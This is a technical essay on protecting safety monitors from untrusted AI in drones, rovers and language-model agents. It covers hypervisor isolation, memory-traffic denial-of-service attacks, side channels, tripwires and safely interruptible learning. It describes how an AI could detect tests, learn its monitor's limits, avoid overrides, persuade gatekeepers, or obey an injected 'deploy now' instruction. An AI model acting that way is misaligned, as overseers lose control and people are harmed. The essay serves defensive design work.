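Hypervisors can divide the shared cache by **cache colouring**. The address of a memory page determines which part of the cache its data can occupy, and pages that map to the same part have the same "colour". If the hypervisor gives the AI's guest only pages of certain colours, the guest's data can never push data of other colours out of the cache.

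Martins and Pinto ran their memory-writing test with and without colouring. For one badly affected benchmark, the results compared with running without a hypervisor were roughly:

| Cache | Other virtual machine | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Idle | Under 1% |
| Shared | Writing | 105% |
| Coloured | Idle | 20% |
| Coloured | Writing | 58% |

Colouring reduced the slowdown caused by interference from 105 percentage points to 38. It also reduced cache misses to about their level without interference. The remaining delay must therefore come from something else the cores share, such as the bus, the memory controller or queues inside the cache.

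The 20% is the overhead of colouring when nothing else is running. It arises because the benchmark has less cache and the hypervisor can no longer use large pages, since neighbouring small pages have different colours. Colouring also divides main memory in the same proportions as the cache, so a monitor that gets one of eight colours gets an eighth of the memory, even if it needs far less.

The hypervisor also needs its own cache colour. With Bao, the delay in delivering hardware interrupts returned almost to normal only when Martins and Pinto reserved part of the cache for the hypervisor as well as for the guests.

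A deliberate attack can do much more damage than a program that just writes a lot. Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, slowed a task on its own dedicated core by a factor of more than 300, whether or not they had partitioned the cache. At that rate, a check that normally takes 2 milliseconds would take more than 600 milliseconds, or more than twelve of the drone's periods. They traced the problem to the writeback buffer, a queue for changed data on its way from the cache to main memory, which colouring does not divide. *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes attacks that a program can carry out without kernel privileges. In tests on two popular embedded processors, these attacks caused slowdowns of up to 56 times.

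A small monitor is probably much less exposed than these figures suggest. Each core on the chip that Martins and Pinto used has 32 kilobytes of private cache for instructions and another 32 for data. A monitor that has its own core and fits in that space rarely needs the shared cache once it is running. But it still has to read new sensor data and messages from shared memory, so its designers need to measure it under attack.

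### Limiting memory traffic

The usual defence against such attacks is to limit how fast each core can use main memory. MemGuard, a Linux module, does this with counters built into the processor. Each core has a budget of memory accesses per period, and a core that exceeds its budget cannot access memory again until the next period.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, tested MemGuard on a real quadcopter with a Raspberry Pi 3. They ran an untrusted autopilot on one of the four cores in a container, and ran the sensor drivers and a simple safety controller outside it. In mid-flight, they started a program in the container that did nothing but read or write a large array. The drone began to drift and soon crashed when MemGuard was off, but only wobbled briefly before steadying when it was on.

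The paper uses containers, which share a kernel, and reports only one flight with MemGuard and one without. But it shows that a program confined to its own core, with no access to the motors, can bring down a real aircraft through memory traffic alone.

Hypervisors can also limit the memory bandwidth of whole virtual machines. *H-MBR* (2025) adds memory-bandwidth budgets to the Bao hypervisor, and they work with any guest operating system. The mechanism slowed non-critical workloads by less than 1% when it renewed the budgets at intervals of 2 microseconds or longer.

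Choosing the budget is the hard part. Chen and colleagues set it high enough for their autopilot to run normally. A large neural network may have to read millions of weights from memory for each answer, so a budget that suits the network may still allow enough memory traffic to slow the monitor. A designer can instead measure the monitor's running time while the guest uses its full budget, then lower the budget until the fallback always finishes on time. The AI may then miss more deadlines, but each miss only triggers the fallback.

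Core-based counters also miss the traffic that devices generate. *CHIPS-AHOy* (Mück, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypervisor that controls this traffic on chips whose internal connections support it. The hypervisor gives critical virtual machines a fixed share of the input-output bandwidth and fixes the shares of devices that could overwhelm the connection, such as network adapters and disk controllers. Some newer Arm processors can partition cache space and memory bandwidth in hardware, and Martins and Pinto urge hypervisor developers to support this.

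### Accelerators

Large neural networks usually need an accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU). An accelerator reads and writes memory by itself, so it needs the same IOMMU restrictions as a network adapter, and its memory traffic can slow the monitor in the same way.

Cittadini, Marinoni and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting AI-powered real-time cyber-physical systems on heterogeneous platforms via hypervisor technology*, designed a drone that tracks moving targets with a neural network. They ran the network on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged by loading a new design. They preferred it to a GPU because a GPU can use ten times as much power and has variable delays that are hard to bound.

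The simplest arrangement is to give the whole accelerator to the AI and build a monitor that doesn't need one. If the two shared an FPGA, the monitor might have to wait for the AI's job to finish, since saving a half-finished job's state is slow. The hypervisor that Cittadini and colleagues use can put time budgets on shared resources, but a budget helps less when the hardware cannot interrupt a job quickly.

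Only the trusted side should be allowed to reprogram an FPGA. In the Pisa pendulum, the FPGA contains the circuit that samples the two angle sensors 16,000 times a second. If the AI's side could load a new design, it could replace that circuit with one that always reports an upright pendulum.

### Sensors, actuators and the network

Designers can settle who owns each device with one rule: **every route to an actuator must pass through the trusted side, and the monitor must use sensor readings that the AI cannot falsify.**

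An intruder in the guest may be able to steer the drone without sending anything through the monitor. Many autopilots accept radio commands from a ground station. If the AI has internet access and the ground station is also online, the intruder might break into the ground station and control the drone from there. The network connection therefore needs the same scrutiny as the serial line to the autopilot.

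An AI can also attack through the channel that connects it to the monitor. In a quadcopter built by Chen and colleagues, the container had no internet access and could reach the trusted side only through one internal network connection. When Chen and colleagues flooded this connection with packets in mid-flight, the drone flew in widening circles. A monitor then detected that the drone's tilt was too far from the target, closed the connection and switched to the safety controller, which steadied it. The ports in the Pisa design are less vulnerable to flooding because each new message overwrites the last, and the safe domain reads one per period however many the AI sends.

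Before giving the AI's virtual machine a camera, the designer has to check which other devices share the camera's controller. The camera itself cannot move anything, but if one USB controller serves both the camera and the motors, a virtual machine that owns the controller can command the motors.

Whether the AI can own the camera also depends on which component uses the images. If only the AI uses them, a false image can lead to a bad command, but the monitor checks that command like any other. If the monitor uses the images to look for obstacles, an intruder in the guest could replace them with an old recording of an empty path, and the monitor would approve a command that causes a collision.

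Moving the camera to the trusted side would solve this. The amount of data would not be a problem, since ten uncompressed colour images of 640 by 480 pixels take up about 9 megabytes, and Martins and Pinto transferred about 850 megabytes per second between virtual machines even under interference. But the trusted side would then need a camera driver and a program that recognises obstacles, probably another neural network. Giving the monitor a simpler sensor of its own is usually better.

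### The rover experiment

The Pisa rover follows this advice. Its monitor relies on a laser scanner, and only the AI uses the camera. Nesti and colleagues explain that lighting and perspective affect camera images, while a laser scanner measures distance directly and doesn't necessarily need a learned program to interpret the results. They divided the rover's computer as follows:

| Resource | Safe side | AI's side |
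|---|---|---|
| Main processor cores | 2 | 2 |
| Operating system | Reduced Ubuntu | Standard Ubuntu |
| Ethernet port | Laser scanner | Wireless link and internet |
| USB port | Motors | Camera |
| Buffer for distances | Write only | Read only |
| Buffer for the AI's commands | Read only | Write only |

Each side also has its own memory. The separate Ethernet ports matter because the laser scanner sends its readings over a network cable. If the scanner shared a network with the internet connection, an intruder might be able to send forged readings to the monitor.

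Every 100 milliseconds, the safe side discards laser points above the rover's height of half a metre, calculates the three distances that determine the safety zone, and writes them to a buffer. The AI's side runs a small neural network that turns the three distances into a forward speed and a turning rate, and writes these to the other buffer. The safe side applies the speed limit for the current safety zone and sends the result to the motors. It uses a timer to limit how long it waits for the AI.

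The team trained the network entirely in simulation, rewarding it for moving forward and finishing the course, and penalising it for collisions. It then drove the real rover without further training. The course was a corridor about 20 metres long with a right turn, a left turn and a few obstacles. At the end, the camera had to detect a QR code, which triggered the rover to stop and spin.

In the normal run that Nesti and colleagues describe, the rover reached the code without a safety stop. The speed limits had no effect because the network could not output a speed above the lowest limit, 1 metre per second.

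Nesti and colleagues simulated a cyber-attack in which an outside user came in through the internet connection on the AI's side and doubled the network's output by changing a multiplier they had built in. They think the rover weaved during the attack because the network had never been trained at that speed.

The safety zones still limited the rover's speed, which is good evidence that the monitor restrains excessive commands whatever their cause. The attack is weak evidence about isolation, because the attacker changed one number on the already untrusted side and did not try to reach the safe side's memory or slow its cores. Nesti and colleagues also present the attack as a test of isolation, but concede that it may not count as a proper cyber-attack.

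The attack also did not test reversing. All three distances the monitor measures are in front of the rover, because the team allowed it only to move forward. But the network's output can be negative, which means reverse. The safe side has to enforce the forward-only rule itself, or an attacker could back the rover into something behind it, where the monitor measures no distances.

More than 99% of 10,000 short messages between the two sides made the round trip within 10 microseconds. The full cycle, including the network, met the 100-millisecond deadline in all 3,000 samples. The team did not repeat these measurements while the AI's side flooded the memory, which would have been a more useful test of the hypervisor's cache and bandwidth controls.

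The greatest weakness is still the Linux system on the safe side, which is in the trusted computing base along with drivers that vendors supplied in compiled form. Bao, by comparison, has about 8,400 lines of code. A hypervisor can protect all this software from the AI but not from faults in the software itself. If the Linux kernel on the safe side crashed at the wrong moment, the motors might not receive a stop command.

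One remedy is to put a small real-time program between the safe side's Linux system and the motors that stops the rover when no fresh command arrives. This would work like the drone's temporal enforcer. The rover would then stop even if Linux crashed, but it would still depend on Linux to calculate the distances correctly.

Nesti and colleagues had to revise the division of devices several times before each side had what it needed. The laser scanner and the internet connection both needed Ethernet, and the motors and camera both needed USB, which made design and debugging harder.

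### A sample allocation for the drone

Suppose the drone's AI now needs a camera and an accelerator, and the monitor runs in its own virtual machine on a four-core chip. A designer might divide the resources like this:

| Resource | AI's guest | Trusted side | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 3 | 1 | Up to a quarter of the processor's time |
| Memory | Fixed region | Fixed region | Under 1% with large pages |
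| Shared cache | 5 of 8 colours | 2 for the monitor, 1 for the hypervisor | Up to about 20%, and no large pages |
| Memory traffic | Fixed budget | The rest | Under 1%, plus time the AI spends waiting |
| Accelerator | Exclusive use, through the IOMMU | Right to reprogram it | The monitor must work without it |
| Camera | Direct access | None | The monitor cannot use images |
| Position sensors | Copies of readings | Direct access | A few microseconds per reading |
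| Serial line to the autopilot | None | Direct access | A few microseconds per command |
| Radio | Data link with no route to the autopilot | Link for the pilot's commands | A second radio |
| Clocks, resets and power | Requests only | Control | More trusted code |

The percentages come from different experiments on different workloads, so adding them up would not give the total overhead. The designer has to measure the total overhead on the finished drone.

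Restricting the serial line and the position sensors adds almost no overhead because they carry so little data. In the quadcopter that Chen and colleagues built, the AI side controlled the motors directly 400 times a second, yet it needed only about 18 kilobytes of sensor data per second and sent back about 12. These restrictions also block the most direct routes to an accident, so they should come first.

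Cache colouring is the most doubtful item. With these shares, the trusted side would get three-eighths of the memory, far more than it needs. If the drone's check normally takes 0.1 milliseconds, ordinary interference might double that, which a 50-millisecond period can easily absorb. A 300-fold slowdown would stretch the check to 30 milliseconds and could delay the fallback past its deadline, but colouring did not prevent the attack that caused such a slowdown. For this drone, a memory budget is probably worth including, and the designer could leave colouring out unless measurements show that the monitor needs it.

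## Keeping the AI from learning about or disabling the monitor

An AI that cannot alter or slow the override controller can still learn from each intervention where the limits are. If it is still in training, it may also learn to avoid interventions in ways its designers did not intend. These are separate problems, and they correspond to three properties that people often treat as one:

- **Protection:** the AI cannot alter or disable the monitor.
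- **Concealment:** the AI has no information about the monitor, so its choices cannot depend on it.
- **Indifference:** the AI's training gives it no reason to prevent or avoid interventions.

A system can protect its monitor, hide it, or run an AI that doesn't try to interfere with it, and it can do any of these without the others. An intruder who has read the hypervisor's source code knows the monitor in detail but may still be unable to change it. A monitor in the guest's kernel can be partly hidden but has little protection, since anyone who takes over the kernel can switch it off. A program that only follows a fixed route, like the one in the drone demonstration, doesn't try to interfere with its override controller even if nothing protects or hides that controller.

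Isolating the monitor in a hypervisor protects it from the AI as long as the hypervisor has no exploitable flaw. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) point out in *The AGI Containment Problem* that people were still finding flaws in leading virtualisation products that let a guest attack its host. Isolation also prevents the AI from reading the monitor's code or stored limits, but the AI can still observe what an override does. Whether the AI is indifferent to being overridden depends on how it learns, which isolation does not change.

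### What fixed rules add

A monitor that applies a fixed rule can't be persuaded to make an exception. Babcock and colleagues regard human gatekeepers as a weak point because people are easy to manipulate. They cite an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI and persuaded people playing its guards to let him out, although the guards had a financial reason to refuse. Others later repeated the result. Role-play is weak evidence about real AI systems, but the advantage of a fixed rule doesn't depend on it. The drone's logical enforcer takes a position, a velocity and a command as input and has no way to respond to an argument.

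The AI might still persuade the person who must acknowledge the rover's safety stop before it can resume, or someone who can change the limits. Babcock and colleagues suggest that beyond some level of intelligence, an untrusted AI should not have two-way conversations with people. A more modest precaution is to keep its messages away from anyone who can loosen the limits.

A fixed rule also doesn't adapt to the AI's outputs. A monitor that learned what is normal from those outputs might gradually start accepting commands it should reject. An AI in training can find weaknesses even in a learned monitor that has stopped learning. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which an AI learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter.

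A fixed rule is easier for the AI to learn because it always produces the same response to a given command in a given state, and any mistake in the rule remains until an engineer corrects it.

### The case for hiding the monitor

An AI cannot plan around a monitor that it has no model of, and it cannot behave well only under observation if it cannot tell when it is being observed. Volkswagen's emissions scandal shows the danger of recognisable tests, because the company's engineers built cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

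Babcock and colleagues expect an AI that knows it is being tested to try to pass, even if it lacks the property under test. They therefore recommend "tripwires", automatic checks that stop the AI if it explores parts of the system that are meant to be off limits. The AI should be unable to remove these checks or inspect them in detail. They also recommend placing intrusion detection in the outer layers of the containment system, where it would be harder for the AI to notice and avoid.

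An AI that behaves well only when observed is a smaller problem for an override controller than for a test. The drone's logical enforcer checks every command, so the AI has no unobserved period in which to break the limits. A test uses a sample of situations to predict how the AI will behave in the rest, and that prediction is unreliable if the AI can recognise the sampled situations.

### An ethical core beneath the virtual machine

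Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *The "big red button" is too late*, rely heavily on concealment. They object that an emergency stop helps only after an AI has begun to misbehave and somebody has noticed. They propose an "ethical core" that runs beneath the AI's virtual machine and regularly tests what the AI would do:

1. At random intervals, the core adjusts a simulated environment until it produces the same sensor readings as the AI's real surroundings.
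2. It copies the AI's virtual machine. The original continues to work.
3. It runs the copy in the simulation and presents a situation with a clearly correct response.
4. If the copy responds correctly, the core shuts it down and lets the original carry on. If not, the core stops both, and a small shutdown program brings the machine to an orderly halt.

In one example, a rescue robot gets credit for each wounded person it reports, and learns that it can get more credit by wounding healthy people. The core might catch this by testing a copy of the AI in simulation before anyone was hurt. The copy's experiences never return to the original, so the original cannot learn from a failed test what leads to a shutdown.

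The idea builds on a proposal by Riedl, in which pressing the stop button moves the AI into a simulation it cannot distinguish from the real world. Arnold and Scheutz prefer to test a copy, partly because the original may have urgent work to do.

The paper presents a preliminary design without experiments, and the design depends on a very good simulator. The paper describes current game engines as realistic enough to test robots completely. That seems optimistic for a machine like the Pisa rover, whose wheel slip was hard to model.

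Arnold and Scheutz also argue that the AI could hardly fake its answers, because a program can easily generate an ethical problem together with its solution, while solving the problem is hard at any level of intelligence. But an AI that cannot solve the problem will fail even if it is honest, and a deceptive AI that can solve it may answer correctly in the test and act differently elsewhere, so the test still relies on concealment.

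An AI that shares a processor with the core may be able to detect it, contrary to Arnold and Scheutz's claim that the AI would have no way of knowing the core was there. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) point out in *Guillotine* that caches and other structures inside an ordinary processor may hold traces of both guest and hypervisor, which can leak information to the guest. The core also adds a simulator and a scenario generator to the privileged software, making that software much larger than the few lines of code that send "hover".

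### What each override reveals

An override controller is harder to hide than an occasional test because it changes what the machine does. If the drone's AI commands 5 metres per second east near the fence and the next readings show the drone slowing down, a gust of wind might explain this once, but not every time the drone reaches the same place. At 20 commands a second, the AI sees the results of 72,000 commands an hour, so designers should assume that an AI that can learn will eventually know roughly where its limits are.

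Letting the AI know the limits is harmless if they are correct. Every action in SafeAct, including the one closest to the limit, leaves the drone in an enforceable state. An honest AI can use the limits to plan a route that needs no interventions, so hiding the fence from it would make the drone perform worse. A hostile AI benefits only where the limits are wrong, for instance because they leave out a hazard. Correcting the limits would prevent the resulting harm, while hiding them might only delay it.

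Shared hardware can also reveal when the monitor is active. *A Novel Side-Channel in Real-Time Schedulers* (2018) shows that a low-priority task can infer when higher-priority tasks run just by observing its own execution. Such a leak weakens any safeguard that depends on the AI not knowing when the monitor runs, though it doesn't let the AI alter the monitor.

### Interruptions the guest's scheduler could not see

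Hiding hypertasks from the guest caused a fault that de Niz and colleagues had to correct in their mixed-trust system. The guest's scheduler cannot detect hypertasks, so it would have counted their running time toward whichever guest task they interrupted.

The table traces a guest task through one period in one of their recordings, comparing the time it ran with the time the scheduler would have charged without a correction.

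| Time on the recording | What was running | Charged without correction | Really used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170.0–180.6 ms | The guest task | 10.6 ms | 10.6 ms |
| 180.6–188.8 ms | Another task's hypertask | 8.2 ms | 0 |
| 188.8–200.5 ms | The guest task | 11.7 ms | 11.7 ms |
| 200.5–220.5 ms | A more urgent guest task | 0 | 0 |
| 220.5–238.0 ms | The guest task | 17.5 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Total | | 48.0 ms | 39.8 ms |

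The scheduler suspended the task at 238 milliseconds for using up its budget, which was therefore about 40 milliseconds. Without the correction, it would have suspended the task at about 230 milliseconds, with about a fifth of its budget unused.

When a task's budget timer goes off, the scheduler corrects it by subtracting any hypertask time recorded in the hypervisor's log and resetting the timer for what remains.

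The log shows the guest exactly when the trusted code ran. This does not weaken the safety claim, because the hypervisor's timer does not depend on secrecy. A designer could reveal less by replacing the log with a running total of hypertask time, which the scheduler would read whenever a task started or stopped, but the guest could still tell that something had run.

### How training responds to overrides

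An AI can learn from overrides more directly if the monitor is active during its training. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that uses reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The robot earns 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring travel time, and the robot learns to stay inside. Another AI might instead learn to disable its off switch.

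*Safely Interruptible Agents* defines an AI as safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. MIRI, the research institute that hosted part of this work, describes it in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) as a new approach to corrigibility, the wider problem of building AI that accepts correction.

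One term in the learning rule can decide whether an AI has this property. Q-learning and Sarsa are standard methods that estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, whether or not the machine takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the machine takes.

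Suppose the reward r is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10, and a forced stop is worth 2. If somebody stops the machine, the target is 9 for Q-learning and 1.8 for Sarsa. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid places where people stop it, and Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the target with one the AI would have chosen itself.

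Langlois and Everitt extend the analysis to any rule that changes an AI's actions, which includes an override controller. An AI might respond by steering towards states where the rule restricts it less, or by choosing actions that do not trigger the rule. Whether it has an incentive to do so depends on what its training optimises:

| What training optimises | Example | Incentive to avoid overrides |
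|---|---|---|
| Total reward, whatever produces it | Evolutionary methods | Steer towards less restricted states and avoid triggering the rule |
| Value of the best next action | Q-learning | None |
| Value of the next action the AI would choose | Corrected Sarsa | None |
| Value of the next action the machine takes | Sarsa | Steer towards less restricted states |

Langlois and Everitt show that both versions of Sarsa learn about the AI's own behaviour, but only one ignores overrides. Whether a method learns about the behaviour it is following or about some other behaviour therefore doesn't predict whether it ignores overrides, although earlier researchers had suggested it would.

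Designers often want the AI to avoid triggering overrides. A drone AI that learns not to trigger the check at the fence has learned to stay inside the fence. Avoiding overrides is dangerous when the AI can do it without avoiding the hazard, perhaps because the limits are incomplete or because the AI can influence what the monitor measures.

Nesti and colleagues trained their pendulum network with an evolutionary method, which can create both incentives. But they trained it in simulation without the monitor's overrides, so the network could not learn from them. They list the ability to fine-tune a network on the real machine as a benefit of their architecture. If designers did this with the same method and the monitor switched on, the overrides would become part of the training.

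Indifference also has drawbacks. Langlois and Everitt note that an AI that ignores changes to its actions will not learn to avoid damaging itself, since damage also changes what its commands do. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an AI that is interrupted at 2 a.m. every night. It should leave its work in a safe state beforehand, which it cannot do if it acts as though the interruption will never come.

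### Where the theory does not fit

Orseau and Armstrong prove that an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate can be safely interruptible in a weaker, average sense. They offer this as a counterexample to some writers' argument that a superintelligent AI would resist being shut down because a shutdown reduces its expected reward. No real computer could run this agent, and their results for practical methods depend on assumptions that an override controller may not meet.

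For Q-learning and Sarsa, "Safely Interruptible Agents" assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, which excludes a crash the machine cannot recover from. The AI must also keep trying every action in every state. The paper therefore makes each interruption random, which leaves the AI some chance to explore, and raises the probability of interruption towards certainty over time.

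An override controller cannot occasionally let the drone cross the fence so that the AI can learn. If it blocks the same command every time, Q-learning gets no data on what that command would have done, and its estimate for the command stays at its initial value. The AI might then propose the command indefinitely. Training in a simulator without the monitor avoids this, because the AI can cross the simulated fence, lose reward and learn to stay away.

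The proofs also describe what happens after unlimited experience and put no bound on how long the AI might keep avoiding interruptions. They assume, too, that the designers chose the right reward. The rescue robot that earns credit by wounding people would still be dangerous if it were completely indifferent to interruption.

Hiding overrides from the AI also conflicts with making it indifferent to them. In both papers, the learning rule uses the action that the machine actually took. Suppose the monitor replaces "fly east" with "hover" without informing the guest. The training record then pairs "fly east" with the results of hovering. The override looks like part of the environment, and even a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid it. As with the time budgets, hiding the monitor's work makes the software above it learn or calculate the wrong thing, so designers who want this kind of indifference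 have to tell the learning program about every override.

### Designing for an AI that knows the monitor

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, security engineers assume that an adversary knows how a system works, and they keep secret only what they can easily change, such as a password or an encryption key. For an override controller, this means asking which safeguards would still work if the AI had read the monitor's source code and list of limits.

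The drone's temporal enforcer would work as before, and so would its logical enforcer if the limits are correct. The pendulum's monitor lacks one-step prediction and would need it first, because a hostile network might exploit the gap. The ethical core would lose much of its value if the AI could use what it had read to recognise a test.

Concealment can still be useful as an extra layer of defence. The CLARE hypervisor uses address space layout randomisation, which puts code and data at unpredictable memory addresses. An attacker who discovers the layout still has to get past the memory protection, and the system can choose a new layout.

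Several defences limit what the AI can learn or what it can do with the knowledge:

| Defence | What it limits | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No shared cores or caches | Traces of the monitor in the AI's timing | Extra hardware |
| Fixed time slots for trusted code | Signs of when the monitor steps in | Idle processor time |
| Frozen weights | Learning from one run to the next | The AI cannot improve in service |
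| Overridden steps kept out of training | Learning where the limits are | Possible bias in the remaining data |
| One-way logs | Reading or altering the monitor's records | The guest needs other data to correct its time budgets |

Fixed time slots hide interventions from a guest that measures lost processor time, because the guest loses the same amount whether or not the monitor intervenes. If a drone's hypervisor always reserved 2 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond period for the fallback, it would take up 4% of the processor's time. The guest could still tell that something else was using the processor, but not what it was doing. The drone's motion would still reveal many interventions.

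Freezing an AI's weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, does not stop it from using what it observed earlier in the same run. Many AI systems also keep some form of memory, which designers need to clear because the AI could otherwise carry information about the limits into the next run. Babcock and colleagues recommend restoring the hardware to a clean state after each test and denying the AI the device access it would need to rewrite firmware, the software built into devices.

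Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving overridden steps out of the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose the monitor intervenes near the fence only when the wind is strong. If the designers delete those steps, the remaining data shows the drone near the fence only in calm weather, and the AI may learn that flying there is safer than it is. Where possible, it is better to train the AI in simulation, without the monitor. If the AI must train on the real machine, the designers can keep the overridden steps, record the action the machine actually took, and use a learning rule that ignores overrides.

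One-way logs let the monitor write a record that people can read and the AI cannot read or change. Babcock and colleagues want such records to show what the AI really computed and to be outside its control. They add that even logs need careful handling if the AI is intelligent enough, since it may intend its outputs to influence whoever reads them. Recording positions, commands and decisions in a fixed numerical format gives the AI less room to influence readers than recording text.

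Not every machine needs all of these defences. If the drone's AI makes mistakes but is not hostile, the designer can tell it where the fence is, freeze its weights before flight and spend the remaining effort on protecting the monitor and checking the limits. If the AI may be hostile, separate hardware and one-way logs are worth adding, but the designer should still assume that the AI will learn where the limits are.

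## Using the design for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, the model writes requests to read a file, open a web page or run a command, and the surrounding software, known as the harness, carries them out and returns the results. An override controller can check each request before the harness acts on it, as it checks a drone's velocities, but it has much less to check the request against.

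Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, use the example of an agent that releases software. It plans a change to a program, runs the tests and a security scan, gets a person's approval and deploys the new version. Suppose an attacker hides the instruction "deploy now" in the description of the bug the agent is meant to fix. If the model obeys this prompt injection, the agent deploys an unapproved version.

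### What the agent lacks

The drone's limits depend on a law of motion that predicts where each command can take it in one period, but no such law predicts the result of a command typed into a computer. That result depends on files, other programs, distant servers and the people who read the output. Gu and Zhu describe this full state as generally too large to list and only partly known. The drone also has to cross the distance to the fence, which gives the override controller time to act, whereas an agent can go from harmless to disastrous in one request. For example, a command that deletes the real database may differ by only one word from a command that deletes a test database.

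The harm a language-model agent does also depends on what its actions mean, whereas flying east at 5 metres per second has the same effect whatever the reason for it. An email that asks a customer to pay an invoice may be routine or fraudulent, and the facts that distinguish the two may not appear in the email.

The agent also has no action like hovering. Doing nothing comes close, because files stay as they are when nobody writes to them. If no approved request arrives, nothing new happens, so an agent seldom needs a temporal enforcer. But stopping can be dangerous when work is already under way. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies, and servers that have begun to install a new release may finish installing it without the agent.

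In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) proposes a "safe halt" as the fallback. In an invented example, an agent manages the power systems of a vehicle fleet. When one overheats, the agent asks to reduce its power. A gateway checks the request's format and preconditions and tries the action in a simulator. If any check fails, a supervisor blocks the command, gives a short explanation and calls a person.

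The halt is safe largely because the designers restricted the agent's tools beforehand. Every command that affects a vehicle is reversible and limited in size, and the gateway labels each request so that an accidental repeat has no further effect. If a tool's effects are irreversible, the check has to come before the action starts.

### Rules that a fixed program can decide

Many useful rules for an agent need no understanding of what it is trying to do. Others depend entirely on that. The figures here are illustrative:

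| Rule | What the check needs | Can a fixed program decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connect only to addresses on a list | The address | Yes |
| Spend at most $100 per payment and $500 per day | The amount and a running total | Yes |
| Make at most 200 tool calls per task | A counter | Yes |
| Run the tests before deploying | A record of completed steps | Yes |
| Deploy only the version that a person approved | A digital fingerprint of each version | Yes |
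| Never send out confidential data | The meaning of the data, however the agent encodes it | Only for known patterns |
| Never install a patch with a backdoor | Everything the patch might do | Not in general |
| Never deceive the reader of a message | The facts and what the reader will believe | No |

Gu and Zhu point out that their checks prevent a password leak if it requires an action that is not allowed at that point, but not if the agent puts the password inside an allowed request.

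Designers can often replace a rule that needs judgement with a narrower one that does not. Instead of forbidding deceptive emails, they can let the agent fill in only the date and amount on a fixed template and send the result only to existing customers. The agent can then deceive people only about dates and amounts, but it also can't answer an unexpected question. Designers can also require a person's approval, which a fixed program can verify, although it cannot tell whether the person understood what they approved.

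### Counting what has already happened

Several of the rules in the table depend on the past, so the override controller needs a reliable record of it. Gu and Zhu keep this record in a Petri net, a diagram of "places" that hold marks and "transitions" that remove marks from some places and add them to others. In the release agent's net, a person's approval adds a mark to one place, and starting a deployment removes it. If there is no mark, the deployment cannot start. The number of marks in that place is always

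approvals at the start + approvals given since − deployments started,

and it can never fall below zero. An ordinary "approved" flag is weaker, because an attacker can use the same approval again. A mark can also carry the fingerprint of the approved version, so that the agent cannot use it to deploy a different one.

Each request has to pass four checks:

1. An interface must match the request to an action in the net.
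2. A validator must accept the details that the net does not record, such as whether an address is on the allowed list.
3. The net must contain the marks that the action needs.
4. A supervisor must accept the state that the action would lead to.

The supervisor's rule resembles the one for enforceable states. Gu and Zhu separate events the supervisor can refuse, such as the agent's requests, from those it cannot, such as test results and human decisions. A program starts with every state that is not forbidden and deletes those from which an event the supervisor cannot refuse could lead outside the set. It also deletes states from which the task can no longer end in success, in stopping without acting or in handing over to a person. It repeats both steps until nothing changes. The supervisor then admits only requests that lead to one of the remaining states, so there is always a safe way to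 finish.

This calculation exposed a flaw in the release process. The company in the example freezes releases during an incident, but in the original design, servers complete a deployment by themselves once it has started. If an incident begins before they finish, the new version goes live during the freeze. An abort command doesn't solve this, because the servers may finish first. A deployment under way is therefore like a drone already too close to the fence to stop, so a safe supervisor can never let one begin.

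The remedy was to change the tool so that the servers first prepare the new version and a separate "publish" command makes it live. The supervisor can refuse that command until the freeze ends. Of the 32 states that the revised system can reach, only the two with a release published during a freeze are forbidden, and the agent can deploy safely from the start.

Gu and Zhu prove that a supervisor that is safe on the net is also safe in the real system under four assumptions:

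- **The net starts with a true record.** If it starts with an approval that nobody gave, the agent can make one unapproved release.
- **The net stays in step with the system.** This fails if the interface mistakes a command to delete the live database for a command to delete the test copy.
- **The forbidden states include everything unsafe.** The supervisor will not prevent a leak that the designers left out.
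- **Nothing happens without the net's knowledge.** The agent must not be able to call the deployment service directly, and somebody must report every incident before the next request.

By their account, the interface is the part most likely to go wrong. It has to translate free text into one of a fixed list of actions, which reintroduces some of the difficulty of understanding language. Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by making the model choose from a menu with fixed fields.

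### What refusals cost

Gu and Zhu tested the checks with a script in place of a language model. The script followed the release process but sometimes asked to deploy too early, because of either an injected instruction or an innocent mistake. They ran 10,000 simulated tasks at each of several injection rates. With the net in place, there were no unapproved deployments, and every task finished, with about 1.5 refusals of innocent requests per task. A simulated classifier that looked for malicious requests let about 15% of tasks end in an unapproved deployment even with no attack, because it didn't stop innocent mistakes.

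The zero follows from the design, since the net cannot start a deployment without an approval. The completion rate is weak evidence of how real agents would perform, because the script always went on to the next step after a refusal, whereas a language model might repeat the request or give up.

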